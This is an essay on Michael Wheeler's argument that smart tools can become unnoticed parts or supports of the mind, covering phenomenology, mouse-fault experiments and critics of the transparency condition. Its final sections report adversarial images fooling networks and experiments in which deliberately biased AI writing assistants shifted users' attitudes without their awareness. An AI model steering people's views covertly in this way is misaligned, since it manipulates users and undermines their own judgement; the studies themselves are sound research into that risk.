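# Michael Wheeler's "The Reappearing Tool": smart technology and the extended mind

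## How tools disappear in use, and when they might be part of the mind

The extended mind is the view in philosophy of mind that things outside the body, such as a notebook or a phone, are sometimes literally part of the machinery of a person's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known statement of this view in 1998, and philosophers have since argued about what an outside thing must be like to qualify. People who use a tool with skill tend to stop noticing it, and one proposal is that a tool can be part of its user's mind only when the user has stopped noticing it.

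In *The reappearing tool* (2018), the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who has himself defended the extended mind, asked what becomes of this idea when the tool contains artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that a smart tool, meaning a device with built-in AI that is closely coupled with a human user, can go as unnoticed as a hammer. He thinks this is dangerous when the tool categorizes things differently from how its user would, and he concludes that designers should make some smart tools noticeable without letting them get in the user's way. If only unnoticed tools can be parts of a mind, these noticeable smart tools will support their users' minds without being part of them. Wheeler does not object to unnoticed tools in general, least of all those without AI.

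### The hammer and the cane

The idea that tools disappear in use comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as people live it. In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger considered a carpenter hammering without trouble. She could step back and think about the hammer, the nails and the workbench as objects, but while the work goes well she doesn't. She is loosely aware of the hammering, without picking out any particular thing, and she sees through the hammer to the job. Wheeler calls a tool transparent when it disappears from its user's conscious awareness during skilled, trouble-free use. The use must be both skilled and trouble-free because a novice notices the hammer, and so does an expert when its head works loose.

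Heidegger distinguished three ways people encounter things. Wheeler explains them, partly with examples from driving, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, a later revision of his argument. A transparent tool is *ready-to-hand*. A thing is *present-at-hand* when someone studies or contemplates it apart from any practical use, as a scientist does when measuring its size and weight. Equipment that is giving trouble is *un-ready-to-hand*, which falls between the other two. A driver with a puncture still encounters the tyre as equipment, though damaged, rather than as a lump of rubber with a certain mass.

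This middle category is wide. Near one end, an expert driver compensates for a slightly weak clutch almost without effort, barely aware of any problem. Near the other, a qualified mechanic diagnoses a recurring engine fault by reasoning explicitly from what she knows about engines. The second case involves more *intrusion*, which is roughly how much a user has to think about the technology. Breakdown is the obvious cause of intrusion, but a device can also make its user stop and think when it works exactly as its designers intended.

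People also call a technology transparent when some person or group can understand precisely how it works inside. Wheeler calls this being "open to understanding", and a technology can have this property without disappearing in use, or disappear in use without having it. A mechanic may completely understand a faulty engine while it takes up her whole attention, so it is not transparent in use. A practised driver may notice the road and not the car, which is then transparent in use even if he has no idea how it works. From here on, "transparent" will refer to disappearance in use.

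Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example, from *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), is a blind person's cane, a tool for finding out about the world rather than changing it as a hammer does. A skilled user attends to the things she locates with the cane, not to the cane itself. Wheeler compares it to her ears. When her hearing is working well, she hears the world through her ears without experiencing them as instruments that gather information. In the same way, she experiences the world as starting beyond the cane, not at the handle. So far, though, the cane and the ears are alike only in how she experiences them, and a clean window also goes unnoticed by the person looking through it without anyone counting it as part of her eyes.

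### Devices that replace or add a sense

Wheeler's best evidence that electronic devices can become transparent comes from tactile-vision substitution, which Paul Bach-y-Rita pioneered. A blind person wears a camera on the head or shoulder, and an array of vibrators reproduces the video image as a pattern on the skin of the back, abdomen or thigh. After a short adaptation, users who control the input by moving the camera or their bodies can reliably judge the number, relative size and position of objects in front of them. They can also reach out and pick the objects up. Some blind users of substitution devices report seeing flashes of light.

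Whether any of this amounts to vision is controversial, but Wheeler's argument does not depend on it. His point is that trained users normally experience objects at a distance rather than feeling the vibrations. Some can feel the vibrations again by deliberate effort, but then they stop experiencing the objects. That makes the case different from simply getting used to something, such as the feel of a watch strap, since the users are perceiving objects by means of the vibrations they do not notice.

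The North Sense, made by the company Cyborg Nest, is a different sort of device because humans cannot ordinarily sense magnetic north. It is a tiny unit encased in silicone, worn permanently on the upper chest and held there by piercings. It vibrates gently when the wearer faces north. Its makers say that the wearer senses the Earth's magnetic field, whereas someone with a compass merely detects it.

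The evidence for that is thin, and all of it comes from people at the company, who had a product to promote. Scott Cohen, a co-founder of Cyborg Nest, wrote a few hours after attaching the device that "immediately sensing my position" had created a permanent memory. He recalled the colours and sounds of the room vaguely but his own position vividly. His colleague Liviu Babitz told the BBC that after several weeks he sometimes failed to feel the vibrations although the device was working. A few hours is very little time to acquire the skill that transparency presupposes. Babitz may simply have stopped noticing the device, as people stop noticing a watch strap, unless he still knew where north was when he felt nothing.

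Wheeler also has an argument, less dependent on these reports, against expecting a device that replaces a missing sense to become transparent more readily than one that adds a new sense. He points out that the line between replacing and adding depends on what humans as a species can normally do. Someone blind from birth has never had sight, so for her the camera and vibrators already add a sense. If they can become transparent to her, then the newness of a sense does not in itself prevent a device from becoming transparent.

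This seems right, and it removes one reason for doubt. Wheeler needs only the possibility, but other added senses may not develop in the same way. A person born blind still has the part of the brain that serves vision in others, and a 2011 study by Tomás Ortiz and colleagues, which Wheeler cites for the reports of seeing light, linked such experiences to the recruitment of that region. Humans have no known brain region for sensing magnetic north. Wheeler calls the North Sense a complicated example because it mainly affects the wearer's sense of her own position and orientation, rather than her perception of things at a distance.

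### Part of the mind, or a support for it

A device that becomes transparent could be part of the wearer's mind or just a very good aid to it. According to *extended cognition* (another name for the extended mind), things outside the body are sometimes genuine parts of a person's mental machinery, with fundamentally the same standing as some of her neurons. According to *embedded cognition*, the machinery stays inside the body. On this view, thinking may depend heavily on outside things, but they only affect the machinery causally and are not part of it.

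Wheeler illustrates the difference with a lost phone. Most people no longer memorise telephone numbers, because the phone stores them. If the phone is part of its owner's memory, so that in some sense she knows the numbers in it, then losing it is equivalent to losing some of her neurons. If the phone merely gives her quick and reliable access to numbers she does not know, losing it may be disruptive and even distressing, but her mind is intact. She cannot ring her friends in either case, and people would behave in much the same way whichever view was true, which is one reason the dispute has been so hard to settle.

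Wheeler uses "extended" in a spatial sense, to mean that the machinery of mind reaches past the skin. The word can mislead because it also suggests improvement. A device may extend the mind, improve performance, or do both. The North Sense may improve its wearer's performance by letting her respond to magnetic north, which she could not do before, but it extends her mind only if it is truly part of her sensory machinery. The technology need not be advanced, since notebooks, tally sticks and abacuses could all extend the mind in the right circumstances.

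### An experiment with a faulty mouse

Most of this rests on descriptions of experience, and not all readers recognise Heidegger's descriptions in their own experience. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, looked for experimental evidence. They searched a large psychology database in December 2009 and found no laboratory work on Heidegger. In their own experiments, students played a simple video game, using a computer mouse to herd a moving dot towards the centre of the screen while counting backwards by threes out loud. The dot always moved away from the pointer, a little unpredictably, so the task resembled balancing a pole on a finger. About half a minute into each one-minute trial, the mouse developed a fault. The pointer then jumped around its proper position and was hard, though not impossible, to control.

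In the first experiment, six students played six trials each, with a three-second fault, while a motion tracker followed the hand on the mouse. To measure how far small fluctuations in the hand's sideways acceleration depended on earlier ones, the researchers added the fluctuations into a running total, cut the total into windows of *n* samples, fitted a straight line within each window and measured the typical distance *F(n)* of the data from the line. They repeated this for other window lengths. If *F(n)* grows in proportion to *n*^*α*, the exponent *α* describes how the fluctuations are correlated over time. A value of 0.5 means white noise, in which each fluctuation is unrelated to the last, while a value of 1 means pink noise, or 1/*f* noise, in which correlations persist over long stretches.

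While the mouse worked, the exponent was reliably above 0.5. During the fault it fell significantly, to a level barely distinguishable from white noise, and afterwards it recovered. The second experiment examined attention. Thirteen people each played one trial with a six-second fault, and the researchers analysed nine of them. These nine counted more slowly during the fault than before or after it. The researchers excluded two people who had lost control of the dot and two who had stopped counting when the fault came and never resumed. The two who stopped counting arguably showed the predicted effect in its most extreme form, so excluding them did not exaggerate the result.

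Dotov and colleagues concede that slower counting is an indirect measure. It shows that something drew attention away from the numbers, but a game that suddenly became harder would do that whether or not the player began to notice the mouse as a mouse. A follow-up by Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017), *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, provides slightly better evidence. They used a stronger fault and found, in two experiments, that players steered worse but remembered more features irrelevant to the task. If the fault had merely overloaded the players, we would expect them to remember fewer. The improvement fits better with Heidegger's picture of a person who has stopped seeing through her equipment and begun to look at it, although a player who had half given up on steering might also look around more.

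In *The Over-Extended Mind?*, Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018) say the group's work showed that breathing, heart rate and skin response all rose when the mouse failed. The 2017 paper itself concludes, more cautiously, that the shift does not necessarily produce a stress response.

Dotov and colleagues also drew a much bolder conclusion from the movement data, that player and working mouse form a single extended cognitive system, which the fault disrupts. They take pink noise as the signature of an *interaction-dominant system*, whose parts alter one another's behaviour so thoroughly that no part has a fixed job of its own. Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, acknowledge that other researchers sometimes dispute this inference, so the 2017 study added a richer statistical measure, which supported the same conclusion. The data may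 also have a simpler explanation, because the fault consisted partly of random noise added to the pointer, and a hand correcting for random jumps may well move more randomly for that reason alone. And a defender of embedded cognition could accept every measurement, and agree that hand and mouse move as one system, but deny that this makes the mouse part of anyone's *mind*.

Later work has not filled these gaps. In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021), again including Chemero, had blindfolded people use either a wooden rod or a hand-held sensor to judge whether they could walk through an opening. The sensor vibrated more strongly as surfaces came nearer. In the 19 people with usable data, the exponents averaged 1.29 for the rod and 1.27 for the sensor, between the values for pink noise and Brownian motion, which wanders more. But no tool failed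 in this study, and the analysis did not include empty-handed movement for comparison, so the pattern might come from the arm's own movement.

The sharpest criticism is in *Bee-ing In the World*, where Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand deny that a faulty tool drops out of the system. They argue that a player with a faulty mouse goes on using it, and that her odd movements make sense as attempts to fix or identify the fault. In their experiment, ten students in virtual reality tracked a buzzing "bee", first by sight and sound, then by sound alone, then with no information about its location. The exponent rose from 0.33 to 0.52 to 0.68 as information was removed, and fell again when it was restored. This does not directly contradict the mouse result, because the experiment measured tracking error and not hand acceleration. But it suggests that a change in the exponent can mark a change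 in how a person engages with her surroundings, even though she remains engaged with them. Dotov and colleagues had already allowed that the faulty mouse never stopped supplying information to the player, and that the interaction became simpler without becoming smaller. On that description, a user can notice a faulty tool and think hard about it while it remains part of whatever system is performing the task.

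## Whether only an unnoticed tool can be part of the mind

If a player can think hard about a faulty mouse while it remains part of the system doing the task, perhaps a tool can also remain part of her mind while she notices it. The *transparency condition* rules this out, since it holds that a tool can be part of a person's mind only if it is transparent in use. Facchin (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, adds the words "among other things" because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a transparent tool may still be outside the mind.

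The carpenter's hammer shows why transparency is not enough to make a tool part of the mind. Facchin imagines neural tissue that did a hammer's job, turning bodily movements into changes in nearby objects. It would be a sort of limb, and people do not usually count limbs as machinery for thinking. Wheeler knows of nobody who openly claims that transparency is sufficient. Defenders of the extended mind usually also require, for instance, that the tool be reliably available, easy to consult and automatically trusted.

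### Where the condition comes from

Wheeler finds the condition in Carter, Clark and Palermos (2018), *New humans?*, which compares conscious attention to the staff checking invitations at the door of a party. The best additions to a person, they write, "need to join" the party without constantly being stopped. Wheeler relies on the word "need". That is slim evidence, since the previous sentence is about what mind-extending tools "should seek" to do, which sounds more like advice to designers than a definition. Evan Thompson and Mog Stapleton were blunter in 2009, writing that anything outside the body must function transparently to count as part of the cognitive system. Clark had called experience "no more than a clue" in 2008, although Andrada (2020), in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, thinks his later work treats it as more than that.

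Wheeler does not take sides here. He calls the condition a point of departure and says that he does not aim to defend it.

One reason to believe that only an unnoticed tool can be part of the mind comes from the best-known example in the field. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, which is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as other people believe it before they call it to mind. Critics answer that Otto believed beforehand only that the address was in the notebook. Clark replied that Otto consults the notebook automatically, without deliberating, so it is transparent to him in the way that memory is to other people. If Otto had to think about the notebook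 first, the critics' description would fit him better.

The other, more general reason concerns where a person meets the world. A novice with a cane, unlike a skilled user, feels it press against her palm and has to work out that she has reached the kerb. Hauser and Naeem (2024), in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, explain the difference with a theory by Rick Grush and Alison Springle, on which the brain uses an internal model to trace nerve signals back to their causes. With practice, the brain traces them to more distant causes and skips the links in between. The person experiences the skipped links, if she experiences them at all, as part of herself.

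### Minds that grow and shrink

If the condition is true, the boundary of the mind moves with the user's attention. Wheeler accepts this and thinks it should not trouble us. A user's mind shrinks back to her skin when her tool breaks, or when she deliberately tries to feel the vibrations of a sensory-substitution device. It can grow again once she stops noticing the tool.

It does trouble Robert Rupert, who argued in a 2009 book that theories of mind should follow a distinction already present in psychologists' models. These models separate a lasting architecture, whose parts are fairly fixed and stably related, from the changing outside factors that combine with it to produce intelligent behaviour. Rupert holds that only the architecture is cognitive, and since he finds that all of it lies within the body, he concludes that the extended mind hypothesis is false. His later paper, *What Is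 a Cognitive System?* (2019), defends a test based on how likely mechanisms are to contribute together.

Wheeler mentions Rupert's view only for completeness and does not argue against it. A tool can meet either standard, persistence or transparency, without meeting the other. A North Sense that someone wears day and night for years does well on persistence even if she never stops noticing it, while a borrowed cane could be transparent for an afternoon before it is returned.

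Hauser and Naeem describe a version of the condition that depends on how a person is disposed to use a tool, rather than on whether she notices it at a given moment. Someone who is disposed to cycle to work still has that disposition on the odd day when she takes the bus. Similarly, Otto's notebook might be part of his mind because he is disposed to use it transparently, even if he occasionally stops to look at the binding. They read Wheeler as holding the moment-to-moment version, on which the notebook is not part of Otto's mind while he is looking at the binding.

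### Whether a brain can leave the mind

Defenders of the extended mind often appeal to the *parity principle*, introduced by Clark and Chalmers, which says that inner and outer resources playing the same role in thinking should be treated alike. If we would call a process cognitive if it happened in the head, we should not deny that it is cognitive just because it happens in a notebook.

Wheeler argues that the parity principle also counts against the transparency condition. Bio-feedback devices can show a person her own brain activity as it happens. She notices the activity, so it is not transparent to her. If a tool stops being part of the mind when its user notices it, then by parity her brain should stop being part of her mind while she watches the display, which is very hard to believe.

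A defender could apply the condition only to external things, which would be consistent with the extended mind hypothesis but would give up treating inner and outer alike. Wheeler finds another answer less disruptive. He suggests that the brain on the display is both transparent and visible, because the person still experiences the world through her brain, and that world includes her brain.

Facchin turns the same difficulty into an argument against the condition. He reasons that inner parts of the mind do not have to be transparent, and that inner and outer resources must meet the same standard, so outer parts do not have to be transparent either. Besides bio-feedback, he uses Daniel Dennett's story in which surgeons move Dennett's brain into a vat, connect it to his body by radio, and let him look at it through the glass. Dennett is attending to his brain, but if attending to it put it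 outside his mind, he would have nothing left to attend with. Facchin calls Wheeler's answer incoherent, at least if transparent and non-transparent are mutually exclusive.

Facchin seems to be right on Wheeler's original definition, because a thing cannot disappear from someone's awareness and also be what she is looking at. The answer works only if "transparent" now means that the person experiences the world *through* the thing, whether or not she also notices it. That is a different property, and perhaps a better one for the purpose, but using it changes the condition.

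### The broken pen

Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, reject the condition that a tool must go unnoticed to be part of the mind. They start from what makes something part of a mechanism. An engineer can establish that a piston is part of a car's engine, and doesn't just affect it, by finding out what it contributes to the engine's working. Neither engineers nor astrophysicists need to consider anyone's experience to identify the parts of a mechanism. They therefore see no reason why experience should settle the matter for the mechanisms of the mind.

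A defender could answer that a mind, unlike an engine, belongs to somebody, so something might have to meet an extra requirement before it counts as part of that person's thinking. Smart and colleagues partly agree. They too connect transparency with the question of whose abilities and beliefs these are, but they deny that it can be used to identify the mind's parts.

Smart and colleagues' appeal to other creatures seems weaker. Researchers have proposed cases of extended cognition in spiders, plants and slime moulds, and Smart has discussed AI systems whose cognition might extend to include things outside them. We cannot check whether a spider's tools are transparent to it, because we have no access to its experience, if it has any. But this shows only that we could not apply the condition to spiders, and it could still be true of them. If a slime mould experiences nothing, then it meets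 the condition in a trivial sense, because it never notices anything. Smart and colleagues do have a fair complaint against anyone who restricts the condition to humans only because humans can report what they notice.

Their stronger objection concerns the relation between function and experience. The usual argument for Otto's extended belief is that his notebook guides what he says and where he goes, as memory does for other people. If Otto had no experience at all but behaved in exactly the same way, we would explain his walk to 53rd Street by the same belief. Clark and Chalmers dismissed one difference in experience, that Otto sees his information on a page while other people simply recall it, so it is odd to insist that another one matters. This is particularly awkward for Wheeler, who has defended the extended mind on functional grounds elsewhere.

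Clark replies that noticing a tool can change how it functions. The more Otto wonders whether his notebook is reliable, the less it works like memory, which people rarely examine in this way. Clark may be right, but then the change in function is what disqualifies the notebook. If Otto noticed the notebook but trusted it and acted on it as before, it would still qualify as part of his mind.

Someone doing long multiplication on paper pays no attention to her pen until it breaks. She then notices it, and it drops out of the process. Smart and colleagues point out that the pen drops out because it no longer writes, which is also why she notices it. The collapse of the working system therefore explains the loss of transparency, rather than the reverse, and the example only appears to show the transparency condition at work.

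The same reasoning fits Wheeler's other example, the sensory-substitution device, although they do not apply it there. The device stops doing its job at the moment its user notices the vibrations, so we cannot tell whether the failure or the noticing has put it outside her mind. Neither example by itself can support the condition that a tool must go unnoticed to be part of the mind. For that, we need a tool that keeps working while its user notices it.

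Smart and colleagues also explain why transparency seemed so important. We say that a fluent user of pen and paper *can do long multiplication*, but we wonder whether someone struggling with the same equipment can use it at all. On their account, cognition is extended when we credit a person with such an ability, or with a belief in the same way, and the mechanism that puts it to work includes things outside her body. Fluent use tends to be transparent, so transparency usually accompanies cognitive extension but isn't required for it. The account also gives a more stable picture of what a person can do, since we would still say she knows how to multiply if her pen broke and she had to fetch another.

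### Tools that people notice while they work

Facchin supplies the kind of example that the broken pen does not. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into rows at the bottom of the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found in 1994 that, besides rotating shapes to get them into position, players rotated them before the whole shape had appeared, to recognise it sooner, and turned shapes repeatedly to see where they would fit. They were using the screen to do what they would otherwise have had to do in their heads. In another study, people copied a pattern of coloured blocks, one block at a time. Eye-tracking showed that they kept looking back at the pattern, for a block's colour when picking it and then for its location when placing it, instead of memorising the whole thing.

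Facchin adds the ordinary case of multiplying 398 by 72 on paper, where the page holds the intermediate results. Philosophers who accept the extended mind generally treat all three as model cases of it. Yet the players look at the shapes, the copiers at the pattern, and people doing sums at the figures, and they would probably do worse if they didn't. Someone who thinks cognition is only embedded will deny that any of these things is part of a mind, but that denial does not support the transparency condition, which is meant for people who believe that minds sometimes extend.

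Andrada argues more broadly that people can use a tool skillfully while paying attention to it. She describes a classical guitarist, from the work of the philosopher Barbara Montero, who plays well partly because he thinks about his movements as he performs. Otto, too, has to pay attention to his notebook to read his own handwriting. Attention also doesn't always feel like effort, for example when someone is absorbed in a hobby.

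Andrada also doubts the model behind this condition, on which a tool becomes part of us by becoming as transparent as our own bodies. Bodies are not transparent to everyone. Iris Young wrote that some women, in a particular time and culture, often experience their bodies as a burden. If a woman notices her own body in this way, it seems unfair to require her notebook to be more transparent than her body. Andrada's other example is the speech-generating device, which some people with speech disorders use to talk. They communicate 15 to 25 times more slowly than people do in natural speech, and using the device does not feel like unaided speaking. She thinks we will misunderstand such experiences if we keep measuring them against experience without a device.

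The case of the burdensome body shows less than Facchin's parity argument, because an arm may be part of a person without being part of her mind. But it does remove a reason for expecting tools that extend the mind to be transparent. Andrada still expects such tools to have a distinctive feel, perhaps one of familiarity or ownership, so she does not treat experience as irrelevant.

### Noticing a tool and relying on noticing it

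Hauser and Naeem think the critics have attacked a crude version of the condition. In their view, what matters is whether a person's use of a tool *relies* on her noticing it, not whether she notices it at all. A novice with a calculator has to think about its buttons and screen to get her sum, while a practised user thinks about the sum. The practised user might also notice that the calculator is red, but she isn't using that fact.

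They apply this to a scientist who watches her own brain activity on a monitor. If she wrongly believed that the activity was someone else's, her experience could be just the same, and no one would be tempted to say that she was using her own brain in a new way. So merely watching her brain does not change how she uses it. But with practice, she could learn to use the display to suppress her alpha waves, a type of brain rhythm. She would then be controlling her brain by attending to it as an object. Even so, her brain would remain part of her mind, because many other processes run through it that do not depend on the display.

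The same point applies to tools. A trained user of a sensory-substitution device could stand in front of a mirror and perceive the device on her own forehead. She would be using the device to notice the device itself, and it would be working perfectly. This is much what Wheeler needed when he said that a brain could be transparent and visible at once. It answers the charge of incoherence by distinguishing between using an object to perceive and noticing that object.

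Tetris is a harder case, since the player does seem to rely on seeing the shapes. Hauser and Naeem reply that the player is doing two things. When she slots a shape into place, she relies on attending to it, and that process is not transparent. They suggest that when she rotates it to find out how it would look, she uses the game transparently, and that her mind extends only into this second process. They admit that this needs further empirical research, but they find it plausible because players seem unaware of the purpose of these extra rotations.

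A Tetris player may not know why she keeps turning a shape, but that is weak evidence that she doesn't notice the shape. She may still be looking closely at it, and it is difficult to see how else she could learn where it would fit. It is easier to see how the numerals in a written sum could go unnoticed, because a numeral stands for a number, and one can think about the number while ignoring the ink. The Tetris shape does not stand for anything else. Its appearance is the information the player wants, and the same is true of the colours in the block-copying task. A useful experiment would draw players' attention away from the shapes with a second task and test whether the early rotations still helped them. If the benefit disappeared, Hauser and Naeem would have to say either that Tetris players do not extend their minds or that a tool can be part of the mind without going unnoticed.

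Their reply also means that there is no single answer to whether an object is part of someone's mind, because it may be part of one process but not of another going on at the same time. That may be true. But the condition they defend is no longer Wheeler's original one, which requires the tool to disappear from the user's awareness. The original condition looks false to anyone who accepts Facchin's examples, and the revised one still lacks evidence.

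### What Wheeler would lose

In one step of his argument, Wheeler uses the condition to get from noticeable design to embedded cognition. He states this step conditionally, so he doesn't contradict himself if the condition is false, but he can no longer conclude that the cognition is embedded. A smart tool could then hold its user's attention and still be part of her mind.

Hauser and Naeem's version of transparency does not let Wheeler conclude that a tool is outside the mind because its user notices it. A headset might light up whenever it offers a judgement, while its wearer takes in the judgement as smoothly as she did before the light was added. She notices the headset, but she does not use it by attending to the light. On their account it may still be transparent in the sense that matters, and so may still be part of her mind. Wheeler's own answer about bio-feedback supports the same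 conclusion, since it allows a person to notice something while she experiences the world through it. To keep the link between noticeable tools and embedded cognition, he would have to show that using the tools he recommends depends on attending to them.

Wheeler's warning about unnoticed errors applies whether a device is part of a person's mind or only a support for it. If she does not notice that the device is sorting things for her, she is badly placed to catch its mistakes.

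## Why an unnoticed smart tool can mislead its user

Wheeler's argument that unnoticed smart tools can mislead their users, and that this matters, has five steps:

1. Deep neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, sometimes classify things differently from how their users would.
2. Companies build these networks into tools that categorise things for people and advise them.
3. Such a tool can become transparent to a skilled user.
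4. Its divergent classifications can then steer what she does without her noticing.
5. If the tool is part of her mind, its classifications count as her own unconscious beliefs, and other people may judge her for them.

Only the last step relies on the extended mind thesis. The other four do not show that the tool is part of the user's mind, since a transparent tool may still be outside it.

### Altered pictures of cars

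Wheeler bases his claim that networks classify things differently from people on a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A deep neural network passes each example it learns from through many layers of simple processing units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the answers improve. Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for very small changes that would make the network misclassify them. People could not see the changes. One network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures classified some altered pictures of cars as not cars, though it had classified the originals correctly. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples.

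Designers can add adversarial examples to the training set so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, because the lump tends to come up again somewhere else.

It is hard to infer from these images what would happen to a shopper or a driver. Szegedy and colleagues were deliberately looking for images that fool a network. Their results show that such images can be very similar to ordinary pictures, but not how often a network will encounter one when nobody is trying to fool it. A network from 2013 is also a poor guide to the systems people use in 2026. Based on this research, Wheeler nevertheless thinks it "very likely" that the output of a network used in a supermarket would sometimes conflict with its user's judgment.

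Wheeler is probably right, but for the more ordinary reason that no classifier agrees with its user about everything. Two people choosing snacks don't always agree either. The altered images also show that a network can agree with people about many ordinary pictures while relying on different features of them. Its past agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the next case than another person's would be.

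Better evidence comes from systems that nobody was trying to fool. Wheeler describes an experimental structure, by the architect Usman Haque and a collaborator, in which people's movements gradually reorganised a neural network spread around the space. The network often sorted the ways people occupied the space into categories that a human observer would not necessarily have used.

A more recent example is AI writing help, which hundreds of millions of people now use. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Another 11,091 people then judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent, more positive and more privileged, and the writers objected to many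 of these changes. The AI presented people's opinions in ways they did not want, which is the kind of divergence that worries Wheeler, although it does not involve classification.

A smart tool that classifies something differently from its user isn't necessarily wrong. Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in 2016, and it would have been less useful to him as an adviser if it had evaluated every position as he did. When a health label differs from a shopper's judgment, the shopper may be wrong, but she won't find out if she doesn't notice the difference.

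### The cognitive assistant

Tools that categorise and advise are already common. Wheeler's examples include tools that recognise spoken commands and tools that help with financial decisions and medical diagnosis. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) note in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary email and word-processing programs now include AI that helps users write.

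It is less clear that these tools can become transparent. The owner of a phone that stores numbers still has to work out whom to call, when and why. Wheeler imagines handing that reasoning over to the device too. He thinks this is barely science fiction, because James Kozloski of IBM had patented technology for a "cognitive assistant". The assistant would monitor its owner's activity, learn the patterns of her life and predict what information she needed at a given moment. It would then supply the information or prompt her to remember it herself.

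If the assistant talked to her, as Siri and Alexa do, she would probably notice it. Wheeler therefore imagines a head-mounted display that projects information into her field of view, as Google Glass was supposed to do. He thinks she could act on the information without noticing that a device supplied it or how the device presented it.

In his later paper, Wheeler considers the objection that a machine that categorises and reasons may be too sophisticated to go unnoticed, even if vibrations on the skin can fade from awareness. He replies that brains do much of their categorising and reasoning without our awareness. A critic could respond that this happens inside the head, whereas people have to see or hear what a device produces. Wheeler answers that a hammer is also outside the head, yet it fades from its user's awareness.

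A display that labels its wearer's situation is not quite like either the brain or a hammer. It conveys a judgement from outside the head, and she has to take in that judgement to benefit from it. The brain's reasoning is sophisticated, but nobody has to perceive it to benefit from it, and a hammer is outside the head but conveys no judgement. Wheeler claims only that it is an open question whether any smart technology necessarily resists transparency, but that is enough to make the danger worth considering.

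*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more familiar and believable case of transparency, in which a taxi driver always has a navigation app running and does not question its instructions while everything seems to be going well. She gets around the city very competently, but could hardly navigate without the app. She must be aware of the directions in some way, since she follows them, but she has stopped asking whether they are right.

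### The shopping trolley

Wheeler's most detailed example is based on the iCart, a real supermarket trolley with a display in its handle that showed which of three health categories a product belonged to. It changed how people shopped. Wheeler imagines a version in which a deep network has learned the categories and the display shows them as colours. The colours fit so smoothly into shopping that the display becomes transparent to the shopper. The network sometimes classifies a product differently from how she would, and her behaviour changes without her noticing. She might go home with a few unhealthy snacks that she believes are good for her.

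Wheeler says that the user "wouldn't notice", but it matters what she fails to notice. Suppose the display turns green for a packet of crisps, and she buys them because of it. She has presumably seen the colour, but she doesn't notice that she would have called the crisps unhealthy. She could hardly notice that, because she never made up her own mind about them. The same thing can happen if she looks straight at the display, knows where the verdict came from and trusts it. But a shopper who no longer thinks about the display may still be surprised when it turns green for lard.

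Not noticing a tool is therefore different from not questioning its verdict. The shopper puts the crisps in her trolley because she doesn't question the verdict. Transparency makes her less likely to question it, because she has fewer occasions to stop and compare the tool's verdict with her own.

People who have already judged for themselves, as Wheeler's shopper has not, are better placed to resist a misleading tool. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether an array of 12 faces was more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they usually kept their own, switching about 33% of the time.

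Wheeler's evidence doesn't fit his conclusion well. An adversarial example produces a gross error, such as classifying a car as not a car, and a user who can see the car is likely to catch it. Wheeler accepts that users will catch some mismatches in time, but he worries more about subtle changes, for instance in how a person classifies other people. Failures on doctored images provide little evidence about such changes. A better test would use a tool with a slight but steady bias.

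### Experiments with biased suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that suggested how their text might continue, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, which 500 other people judged, and their answers to a survey about social media afterwards.

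Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people in total, for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an assistant offered suggestions biased towards one side, and in a later survey their attitudes had shifted towards that side. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Participants tended not to think that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed, and warning them did not help.

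Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-written arguments. According to Digital Watch, the researchers attribute this to people effectively writing the biased views themselves, which can change what they think. If people who used none of the suggested text also shifted their views, that cannot be the whole explanation, and reading the suggestions may have been enough for them.

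These participants mostly missed the bias and its effect on them, but they may still have noticed the tool. The suggestions appeared in front of them as they wrote, and the researchers had even warned some of them about the bias. The experiments therefore support Wheeler's conclusion, that AI can steer people without their noticing, better than they support his explanation, that people miss the steering because they have stopped noticing the tool.

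*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another way people could miss a tool's influence. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had supplied the ideas they chose from. A writer in this position can approve of every sentence she accepts and still produce a one-sided text, because the ideas that would have balanced it never came up. The researchers caution that their work is not strictly causal.

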